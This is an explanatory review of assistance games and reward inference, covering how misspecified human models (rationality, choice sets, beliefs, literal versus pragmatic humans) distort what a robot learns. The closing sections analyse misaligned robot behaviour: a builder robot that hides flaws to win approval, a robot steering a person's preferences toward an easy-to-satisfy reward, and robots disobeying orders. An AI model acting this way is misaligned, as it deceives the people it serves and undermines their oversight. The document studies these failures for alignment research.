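Missing features also make a robot obey less than it should, while extra, irrelevant features make it obey more, as Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Suppose a self-driving car models its owner's taste for speed and comfort but has no feature for grip. If she tells it to slow down in the snow, the order looks like a mistake. A car with more features can explain the order in more ways. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model, and their robot with extra features still earned more reward than one that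 obeyed blindly.

One proposed test for missing features is whether a robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood would obey the person's first order. Such a robot picks the θ that makes her orders most probable. With only one order to explain, some θ will usually make that order a good one, so the robot should nearly always obey it. If the robot is about to disobey, it has reason to suspect that its list of features is incomplete, and can switch to obeying.

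### How often does she make mistakes?

Suppose a person has one of two goals, which the robot considers equally likely. She chooses between two actions, and the right one for her goal is worth 1 more to her than the wrong one. If β = 1, she picks the right action with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

Suppose she picks the wrong action. A robot that knows β = 1 is then 73% sure of the wrong goal, the correct belief given what it has seen. A robot that assumes β = 5 expects her to pick the wrong action only 0.7% of the time, so after this single action it is 99.3% sure of the wrong goal.

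How much this overconfidence hurts depends on what the robot can do next. Suppose it has to pursue one of the goals, earning +1 if it chooses correctly and −1 if it doesn't, but can first ask a question, which gets a truthful answer and reduces its reward by 0.1. Asking first always earns 0.9. The robot expects 0.46 from acting at once if it is 73% sure and 0.99 if it is 99.3% sure, so it asks in the first case but not in the second.

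| Person's β | β the robot assumes | Robot's confidence after one action | How often its favoured goal is right | What it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | Asks | 0.90 |
| 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 73% | Acts | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 99.3% | Asks | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | Acts | 0.99 |

Here, overestimating β reduces reward by 0.44 and underestimating it reduces reward by 0.09, so an unsure designer should guess low. If the penalty for asking the question were 0.5 instead, overestimating β would reduce reward by only 0.04 and underestimating it would reduce reward by 0.49. The safer guess depends on the penalty for asking.

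More evidence reduces the harm in this example. Each action multiplies the odds on one goal by e^β, so a wrong β changes how confident the robot is but not which goal it favours. If her actual β is 1, there is only about a 5% chance that most of her first 11 actions point to the wrong goal. A robot that assumes β = 5 will be at least 99.3% sure of one goal after every odd-numbered action, but by the eleventh it will usually be right.

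More evidence doesn't help if the person's mistakes are systematic. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a myopic person in a grid with a reward nearby and a larger one further away. She plans at most four steps ahead, so she never considers the distant reward. A robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. She makes the same choice every time, so further observation makes the robot more confident in its mistake.

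One study used randomly generated decision problems and a driving simulation to compare robots that knew which kind of irrationality a simulated person had with robots that always assumed she was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The wrong assumption hurt reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some irrational people were even easier to learn from than rational ones, as long as the robot knew how they were irrational.

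### What else could she have done?

The robot also has to know which options were available to the person. Suppose a person who prefers plums takes a lemon from the fruit bowl every morning because the plums have run out, but the robot believes the bowl holds both. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 1 between the fruits, each lemon she takes multiplies the robot's odds that she prefers lemons by about 2.7. Starting from even odds, the robot is 99.3% sure after five mornings that she prefers lemons. The probability should still be 50%, because she had no choice.

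The opposite error is milder. If the bowl holds both fruits and the robot thinks it holds only lemons, the robot learns nothing from her choice, but it doesn't draw a false conclusion either.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classify errors of this kind and find that some do no harm on average. Others can be catastrophic, according to the summary of their work by Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In the fruit-bowl example, the robot ends up with the opposite of the truth even though the person never makes a mistake. A robot in a real kitchen could easily make this error if it can see a jar on the top shelf but doesn't know that she can't reach it.

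### What does she think will happen?

A person who chooses sensibly given her beliefs can still mislead the robot if those beliefs are wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, mention two well-documented cases. People underestimate the effect of inertia on thrown objects and overestimate their control over random events. Hong and colleagues model this illusion of control by raising the true probability of each outcome to a power n and rescaling, which makes likely outcomes seem even more likely.

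Suppose a person can stop at a safe place worth 1 or try for a goal worth θ, and that the attempt succeeds 70% of the time. With n = 2, she believes that it succeeds 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84% of the time, so she will try for any goal worth more than about 1.18. A robot that assumes she knows the true odds will conclude from her attempt that the goal is worth at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the goal is worth 1.3 to her, she would have been better off in the safe place, and the robot will wrongly help her take the risk.

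Real people made a similar mistake when Hong and colleagues asked ten of them to play Lunar Lander. The players didn't allow enough for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. A robot that assumed they were skilled pilots would tend to infer that the pad was closer than it was.

The robot can try to learn what the person believes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, modelled people who act on their own beliefs about the physics. Hong and colleagues report that learning these beliefs explicitly made the inferred reward more accurate. But the same behaviour can fit more than one set of beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers the different models of the world that could explain an agent's actions, and works out the range of things the agent might do in a new situation. A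 robot that planned for such a range would be more cautious than one that relied on a single guess.

### What if she changes her mind?

A standard assistance game treats θ as fixed, so the robot gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence. Suppose the person with β = 1 pursues one goal for 100 actions and then switches to the other. Her new actions count against the old goal at the same average rate as her earlier actions counted for it, so the robot needs to see about 100 more actions just to return to 50/50.

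Designers can help the robot notice a changed preference sooner by having it assume that θ can change. If the robot assumes a 1% chance of a switch before each action, its confidence in any value of θ before that action can never exceed 99%, and it will usually notice a real switch within roughly ten actions. However, it will always have some doubt about a preference that never changes.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game still optimizes against a fixed model of human preferences, even if that model includes uncertainty, and that the inferred reward may stop applying once the AI has changed the environment. For example, someone who wants the window open may want it closed after the robot has turned off the oven. A reward that depended on the room's temperature would handle this, but only if the designer had thought of temperature. The paper also questions whether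 people have a utility function for the robot to estimate. It has no experiment to show how much harm a fixed reward does in practice.

A person's behaviour can also change while her preferences stay the same, as when she is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people, including Reddy and colleagues' work on mistaken beliefs, assumed that the person's policy stays fixed. Its method infers the reward of someone whose policy is improving, and makes weaker assumptions about how she learns than the assistive bandit study did. A household robot would also have to tell whether a person is getting better at pursuing one goal or has switched to another.

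### Can the robot learn the human model?

Any assumption about the person may be wrong, which is a reason to learn the human model from data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that her behaviour alone isn't enough to do this.

They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all her skills and biases. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R). To give the robot the best possible chance, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows her policy perfectly. Suppose she always walks towards the lemons. There are at least three explanations:

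- She wants lemons and plans well.
- She wants to avoid lemons and always does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She has no preferences, and her planner produces this walk whatever the reward.

All of these predict the same steps, so no observation of her walking can distinguish between them. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. So whatever the robot does, there is a reward it can't rule out under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

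A robot can't rule out the strange planners by watching a person in more environments, because those planners can produce her behaviour in all of them. Watching a rational person in enough different environments can often resolve the other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning.

Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, does not rule out the explanation in which she wants to avoid lemons, even though it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Replacing R with −R and p with a planner that reverses its input adds only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation without preferences needs little more than a description of the policy, so it is close to the simplest possible.

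The true explanation is probably more complex than these, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, it may need to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results about complexity hold only for programming languages in which steps like reversing a reward take little code, though it's hard to see why a sensible language would need much code for a minus sign.

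People work out each other's preferences and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. A robot needs such assumptions too, and it can't get them by observation alone. Asking the person doesn't fully solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour that the robot has to interpret, and what people say about their values can depend even on the order of the questions.

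The theorem doesn't rule out reward inference, because a robot that assumes Boltzmann-rationality already has a normative assumption. But the theorem implies that the robot can't check this assumption from the person's behaviour alone, since a wrong planner combined with a wrong reward can fit that behaviour perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising approach, from a paper then under anonymous review, that makes two extra assumptions. It assumes that people are close to Boltzmann-rational, so the learned planner starts as Boltzmann-rational and adapts to fit what they do. It also assumes that the planner can be trained by supervised learning, from examples of the behaviour it should produce.

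Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a robot can learn the planner from demonstrations. The robot used a differentiable planner, an approximate planner that can be trained like a neural network. This sometimes gave a more accurate reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the differentiable planner was less accurate than an exact one, and this loss was much larger than the gain. More accurate differentiable planners could reduce the loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

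### Do small errors stay small?

If no human model will ever be perfect, it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one about this. In both, the robot picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable, and the error in the human model is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

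The discouraging theorem assumes that the person's actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any margin greater than zero, there is a person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that margin and whose most likely actions are exactly those observed. Yet the robot's squared error in θ for this person is more than half the largest possible.

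The construction gives this person a strong attraction to a tiny range around each observed action. These ranges are so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes, but all the robot's evidence falls inside them. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to match the dataset exactly. That seems right, though someone trying to deceive the robot might do it deliberately.

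The encouraging theorem bounds the average error:

average of ‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the right covers the situations the person encounters. With c = 1, an average divergence of 0.01 limits the average squared error to 0.02, so the typical distance is at most 0.14. An average divergence 100 times smaller would lower this limit to 0.014.

The theorem requires a single θ to explain the person's behaviour best. It also requires the log-probability of each action, both for the real person and in the model, to be strongly concave in θ, with c measuring how sharply it curves. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a three-by-three grid where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

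They then bound the divergence for particular errors. For a person who discounts the future by γ\* when the robot assumes γ, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

This bound goes to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it is usually far too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. A model that assigns equal probability to all five actions would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The bound is lower than that only when the discount factors differ by less than about 0.00002.

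The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were myopic, overconfident about their control or still learning to play, in grids and in Lunar Lander. Small errors in the human model consistently led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a network to imitate ten human players and tested a series of human models ranging from a near-optimal pilot to this network. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model approached the network.

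These tests were fairly easy because θ was a single number in each, either the value of the goal (in the grids) or the position of the landing pad (in Lunar Lander). The human models in the last test also moved directly from the wrong answer to the right one, which may not happen when a researcher fixes one bias at a time.

### Tiny errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate reached much more pessimistic conclusions in two papers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) asks what a robot would learn from unlimited data. If the robot assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, it learns a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when, in every situation, her most likely actions are the best ones. An erratic person can meet this condition, but a myopic one often won't. If the robot also has to rank all other policies correctly, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong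 β. A robot that assumes people are perfectly optimal can't tolerate any error.

A wrong β is harmless here because a Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend only on β multiplied by her reward. If the robot assumes a β five times too large, it infers rewards five times too small, which doesn't change which action is best. This is consistent with the overconfident robot in the table, which had seen only one action. The scale of the inferred rewards does matter when the robot weighs them against a fixed penalty, such as one for asking a question.

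In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate also showed that the discount factor and the transition rules, which describe how the world changes, have to be exactly right to guarantee the right optimal policies. Their 2024 paper shows that slightly wrong values don't guarantee even a similar reward, contrary to what they had expected. It uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition rules, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

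The result for discounting uses potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the person moves from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. She gets a bonus for arriving in a state and loses it when she leaves. If her discount factor is γ, these terms cancel over time, so they don't affect her choices and the robot can't detect them.

Suppose the robot assumes γ = 0.990 and can't rule out a Φ of 10,000 for the kitchen. If her real discount factor is 0.989, the Φ terms no longer cancel, and every arrival in the kitchen is worth an extra 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, which outweighs a +1 for the right fruit. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so any error in γ, however small, can have this effect.

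The result for transition rules is similar. Suppose a person thinks an action has two equally likely outcomes, one worth +1,000 and the other −1,000. The average is zero, so the person ignores these amounts. If the real probability of the +1,000 outcome is 51%, the average is 20.

Skalse and Abate also prove that slightly misjudging how often the person takes each action can reverse the inferred preferences. Someone who picks lemons 50.1% of the time and someone who picks them 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but by this measure their rewards are as far apart as possible. This may not matter much if both people are nearly indifferent, but it matters a lot if they care deeply and choose almost at random. The robot can't tell from their behaviour which is true.

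### Why the theorems seem to disagree

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A family in which one θ fits best | Every reward, unless the designer restricts them |
| Measure of error | Distance between the values of θ | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Type of guarantee | Average over datasets | Worst case |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Small error | Error can be large |
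| Wrong β | Error even with unlimited data | No error |

Both sets of theorems can be true because they make different assumptions. Potential shaping produces many rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that one θ fits best. Their concavity condition also rules it out, because the log-probability can't curve downwards between two values of θ that predict exactly the same actions.

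Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether their concavity condition usually holds. They also criticize measuring error by the distance between rewards. A reward and its opposite are close together if both are small, although they lead to opposite actions. Two rewards can also be far apart and lead to the same actions, as the last row of the table shows. If the true θ is 1 and the robot assumes a β five times too large, it infers 0.2, which is a substantial error by Hong and colleagues' measure.

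Skalse and Abate are right that reward inference has no general guarantee, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could be catastrophic. But the worst cases need rewards like the 10,000 for entering the kitchen, which a designer who allows only lemons and plums has excluded. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but add that the true reward must then be among those that remain. A longer list of possible rewards is more likely to include what the person wants, but it also lets tiny errors in the human model do more damage.

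*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a case between these extremes, in which the demonstrator acts on a slightly mistaken version of her own reward. It finds that the learned reward works about as well in new environments as she does, apart from the usual error from limited data. A wrong β again only rescales the reward, within limits. The result covers someone who slightly misunderstands the task, but it assumes that a single reward close to her true one explains her behavior in every environment. A strongly myopic person may not meet that condition.

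Watching her in several environments can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions change the state, the learned reward will transfer to new ones even if the robot can't identify it completely. This reduces the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because their strange planners fit her behavior in every environment.

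## What if the human does not play the game the robot assumes?

A wrong β or a missing option can mislead any robot that infers rewards. A robot that plays its half of an optimal pair also assumes that the person knows how it will interpret each of her actions and chooses them accordingly. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen game, for example, doing nothing on the first move means that the person wants a sandwich. Someone who doesn't know this code might do nothing because she is looking for a knife, and the robot would still infer that she wants a sandwich.

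A designer can leave this assumption out by building a literal robot, which assumes a literal human, instead of a pragmatic one. Since real people may or may not be teaching, there are four possible pairings, and in two of them the robot is wrong about the person. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which of these two mistakes is worse. (They call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic".)

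### Walking on the grass

In their example, a robot watches a person walk somewhere and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass, to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both kinds of human keep to the pavement.

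Suppose the robot starts at 50/50 and sees her on the pavement. For a literal robot,

P(forbidden | pavement) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

A pragmatic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on it.

To see how this difference reduces reward, suppose the robot earns +1 for treating the grass correctly and −1 for getting it wrong, and can first ask a question at a penalty of 0.1. After seeing the human on the pavement, the literal robot asks because guessing has an expected reward of only 1/3, whereas the pragmatic robot never asks.

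| Robot | Human | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 1.00 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.95 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.925 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 0.50 |

The literal robot asks a few unnecessary questions when the human is teaching. The pragmatic robot, when paired with a literal human, wrongly avoids the grass a quarter of the time and is certain that avoiding it is correct.

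Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where human and robot share a payoff. The proof takes three steps:

- The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so with her it does at least as well as the literal robot.
- The pedagogic human is by definition someone who does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would.
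- The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so with her it does at least as well as the pragmatic robot.

The person doesn't have to be a perfect teacher. She only has to do no worse than if she weren't teaching at all.

The theorem gives the order but not the size of the gaps. It also assumes a teacher whose teaching works on a literal robot. Someone who has learned the sandwich code is teaching a pragmatic robot. A literal robot may learn nothing from her pause, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would do well with her.

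### Sixty people on coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan then tested the four pairings on data from an experiment that Ho and colleagues published in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point.

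One group was paid only for its own points. The experimenters told the other group that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The second group was clearly trying to teach, since its members were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once.

Both robots started with equal belief in all eight rewards, watched a demonstration and guessed the most probable reward. The pragmatic robot assumed that the person valued both her own points and any increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward. Its parameters were those that best matched people's demonstrations in a later paper by Ho and colleagues, so its model of teaching was not crude.

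The pragmatic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the theorem predicts, and significantly worse with them than the literal robot did with teachers. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, which the theorem does not predict. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot still failed to gain the advantage it was built to have with teachers. It did have that advantage with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly.

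### Why real teachers were harder to read

Milli and Dragan suspected that people vary in how much they teach, even when they have a reason to, so they checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model fitted each participant better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who had no reason to teach, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who did.

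They then simulated a population in which only 70% of the supposed teachers taught. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In another simulation, each person mixed teaching moves with literal ones. The pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time when everyone used an even mix, which best fitted the participants as a group. Its accuracy again fell to 90% when each simulated person used the mix estimated for a real participant. So differences between people reduced accuracy more than the average share of literal moves did.

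This explains only part of the result, because a drop of about ten percentage points would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead of the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot performs better when they do. They consider this a stronger reason to choose the literal robot than the variation in teaching.

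Giving the pragmatic robot a better model of people did not improve its performance, even though the mixed model it used predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model. A model can be good for predicting what people do and still be bad for inferring what they want. For example, a robot might learn to predict perfectly whether someone walks round the left or the right side of a table, but learn nothing about why she is crossing the room.

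Milli and Dragan give a small counterexample, adapted here to fruit. Suppose someone wanted lemons in three games, and stepped towards them twice and waited once. In six other games she wanted plums, and stepped towards them four times and waited twice. In an accurate model, she waits a third of the time whichever fruit she wants, so a robot that starts at 50/50 learns nothing when she waits. In a worse model, she waits two thirds of the time when she wants plums and a third of the time when she wants lemons. A robot with this model becomes two-thirds sure of plums after a wait, which happens to be right, because two of the three waits came from games in which she wanted plums. The worse model does better here because its error cancels the error in the robot's prior, which was 50/50 although she wanted plums twice as often as lemons.

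Language models also tend to interpret people pragmatically, and feedback alone does not easily stop them. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three models incomplete instructions from a pragmatic speaker, who left out what the context made obvious, and a literal speaker, who meant only what she said. The models filled the gap from context in 89% to 98% of cases with the pragmatic speaker. With the literal speaker, even when feedback suggested that this was probably a mistake, Claude still did so in 92% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%, though the models reported less certainty about her incomplete instructions. Some people in a related experiment also kept the pragmatic reading and only became less confident in it, while others began to choose more randomly. In Milli and Dragan's ranking, a pragmatic listener paired with a literal speaker comes last.

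### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

In the grass example, the literal robot loses little by being wrong about the person. It loses much more in an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac, July 2026).

A person and a robot are building a four-block shape. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The person adds one block, then the robot adds one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The pair gets +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

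Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants the wide shape. A literal human who wants the wide shape has to put her block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so she puts it at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot therefore believes

P(wide | side) = (b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest belief in the wide shape she can produce, because a block on top would count against it. If b = 0.2, the belief is 0.4/1.2, or one third. The robot still gives the tall shape twice the probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put hers on top instead, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. She therefore can't get the wide shape when b = 0.2, or for any other b below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below one half.

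The ceiling doesn't come from human error. The calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake, and allowing for mistakes would only lower the robot's belief. It comes from the fact that her best move for one shape is also a perfectly good move for the other. If k actions are equally good for what she wants and m actions, including all of those, are equally good for the alternative, the ceiling is

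mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

In this example k = 1 and m = 2. If the alternative had allowed ten equally good moves, her choice would have been much stronger evidence, and the robot's belief would have risen from 0.2 to 0.71.

In a longer game, later moves might correct the robot. Here the robot's next block finishes the shape before the person can correct the robot, so Lazarski and Fisac call it incorrigible in the short term.

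### One round of signalling

The pragmatic robot escapes the ceiling by modeling a person who considers how a literal robot would respond to her. Lazarski and Fisac make this literal robot Boltzmann-rational, with its own β, so it usually chooses the best action given its belief but sometimes chooses a worse one.

With a β of 1 for the imagined robot and b = 0.2, a block at the side leaves it unsure, and it puts its block on top with a probability of only 66%. A block on top makes it certain of the tall shape, and it then puts its block at the side with a probability of 88%. The person can use these probabilities to work out what each move is worth to her:

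| She wants | Value of a block at the side | Value of a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Starting with the top block makes the robot less likely to slip afterwards, so someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start there. Only someone who wants the wide shape starts at the side. A pragmatic robot that follows this reasoning takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, adds its own block there, and finishes the shape the human wanted.

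Both players can derive this code without agreeing on it beforehand, by starting from what a literal human would do. That makes it less arbitrary than a convention two agents develop while training together. But the code depends on the imagined robot making mistakes. If that robot never made any, it would build the tall shape whatever she did, so she would have no reason to prefer either move, and her choice would carry no signal.

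Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game under certain conditions. The best moves for each goal must not also be best for another goal. With these moves, the pair must earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Someone with four possible moves can therefore signal one of at most four goals with a single move. They leave for future work the case where several goals share a signal and the robot has to tell them apart over several moves.

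The proof also requires the human to be perfectly rational in the limit. In the example with b = 0.2, the paper's formulas imply that a block at the side convinces the pragmatic robot only if the human's β is above about 2.7, and that the robot's belief reaches 95% at a β of 10. These figures depend heavily on how reliable she imagines the literal robot to be. If its β is 10 instead of 1, it rarely makes mistakes, so a person who wants the tall shape is almost indifferent between the two moves, and the required human β rises to about 545. A designer can choose the imagined robot's β for the calculation but cannot control what a real person imagines.

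Once the planner knows the best joint moves for each goal, the method needs little computation, because the work grows only with the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of human and robot actions. It also checks whether each goal has its own free signal, so the robot can tell when it shouldn't rely on the code. But the only test so far is this simulated two-goal example, with no human participants.

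### Does this answer Milli and Dragan?

Lazarski and Fisac answer the earlier criticism by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, and that this gives people more control over the outcome. We can test this claim on their own example. The table shows how often each robot would build the right shape. Every robot starts with b = 0.2, but in the last two columns people want the wide shape half the time.

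| Robot | Teacher, wide wanted 20% of the time | Literal human, 20% | Teacher, wide wanted 50% of the time | Literal human, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Pragmatic | 100% | 60% | 100% | 75% |

When the robot's prior is right, the results match Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pragmatic robot does worse than the literal robot with literal humans because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide one. It does better only if more than half of people teach. If 70% do, as in the experiment with coloured tiles, it would be right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the literal robot. But if only 5% of people wanted the wide shape and the robot knew this, almost 90% of people would have to teach for the pragmatic robot to do better.

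When the prior is wrong, the pragmatic robot does better with both kinds of people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, and that assumption fails when the robot has a false prior.

Lazarski and Fisac are therefore right that a pragmatic robot can be easier to correct, and the benefit is largest when the robot starts out confident and wrong. Their claim that this holds regardless of how accurate the model is goes too far if the aim is to build the right shape as often as possible, as the 60% in the table shows. They also haven't yet explained why real teachers confused the pragmatic robot in Milli and Dragan's result in ways that variation in teaching couldn't account for. A designer with good data on what people usually want should probably start with the literal robot, while one who distrusts the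 robot's prior has a better reason to try the pragmatic one.

### The builder who can hide flaws

A robot that assumes the human plays optimally can also treat manipulation as acceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *CSRBAI talks on preference specification* (2016) includes a talk in which Hadfield-Menell followed up the original work on assistance games with a design for agents that accept correction. In a discussion afterwards, people looked for cases where the approach would fail, including one about a robot that builds houses.

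A robot builds houses, and a person either approves each one or has it torn down. If the robot builds openly, the house is flawless 80% of the time, and she can see any flaws. The robot can also hide the flaws, which always works. An openly built house is worth 10 if she approves it, and any house she has torn down is worth 0, so building openly is worth 8 on average. If she approves a house with hidden flaws, it is worth −100 if she objects to manipulation and +11 if she thinks manipulation is wonderful. The robot initially considers these two possibilities equally likely.

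If the robot assumes optimal play, it expects a person who objects to manipulation to tear down any house with hidden flaws. The worst outcome it foresees is therefore 0, and the first such house is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.5. A house built openly is worth 8, so a robot with only one house to build would build it openly. But the robot would also learn from her decision whether she objects to manipulation. If it has three houses to build, hiding the flaws in the first and then following her apparent preference is worth 5.5 + 9.5 + 9.5 = 24.5, compared with 24 for building all three openly.

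The real person can't see the hidden flaws, so she approves the house. The robot concludes that she likes manipulation and hides the flaws in every house from then on. If she objects to manipulation, each of these houses is worth −100 to her, while the robot calculates +11.

The same assumption can make a robot unhelpful in more ordinary ways. Suppose she wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The robot assumes that she plays optimally, and so could have solved it if she had wanted to. When she gives up, it infers that she doesn't care about the puzzle. If giving a hint has any downside at all, the robot never gives one.

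### Would the robot want to manipulate her?

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued more broadly that a robot whose goal depends on what it learns about a person has an incentive to influence what it learns, so that it ends up with a reward that is easy to maximize.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that he couldn't construct any Bayesian agent that would do this, even one with a badly wrong model of people. In the usual setup, the person's preferences exist before the robot acts, and what she says is evidence about them. If the robot knows that its own actions determined what she said, it learns nothing about her preferences from her words. If it doesn't know this, it sees no reason to try to change what she says.

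This seems right about the motive, but it doesn't prevent the harm in the house example. That robot expects the person to refuse if she objects. It manipulates her only because its model of her doesn't allow for her being fooled, not because it is trying to trick her into approving.

Another commenter, jessicata, gave a worked example. A robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Receiving it is worth +5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. The robot assumes that she will report her preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has had heroin. Giving her heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the robot would learn just as much by asking her without giving her any, so it doesn't give her any.

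The result changes if the robot uses one model to predict what she will say and another to interpret it. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that she will ask for more heroin once she has had some. The second model treats such a request as 80% reliable, so the robot expects to become 73% sure that she likes heroin. Giving her heroin then appears worth about +2.3. Christiano and jessicata objected that this would be a strange way to build a robot, and jessicata added that nobody had proposed it for assistance games.

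Armstrong answered that the robot doesn't need contradictory models. It could assume that she is perfectly rational and likes heroin whenever someone forces it on her. This assumption predicts her behaviour correctly and implies that every choice she makes is the best one for her. He later formalised the argument in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, where a person pursues one goal if the robot manipulates her at the start and another if it doesn't. If rewards can depend on the whole history of the game, a single reward can cover both cases by rewarding the first goal after manipulation and the second without it. The robot can then truthfully claim to be only learning her reward, but its opening move decides which goal she will pursue, so it can choose whichever is easier to satisfy.

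A standard assistance game excludes rewards of this kind, because its reward depends only on the current state and actions. One reader suggested that the standard game may be unable to represent manipulation, since both players see the whole state and the state doesn't include what is going on in the human's mind. Another asked whether any of this was a reason to reject assistance games, since a robot can hardly be expected to know what someone wants if she can't work it out herself. That is a fair reply about people with confused preferences, but the person whose house has hidden flaws knows exactly what she wants and just can't see the flaws.

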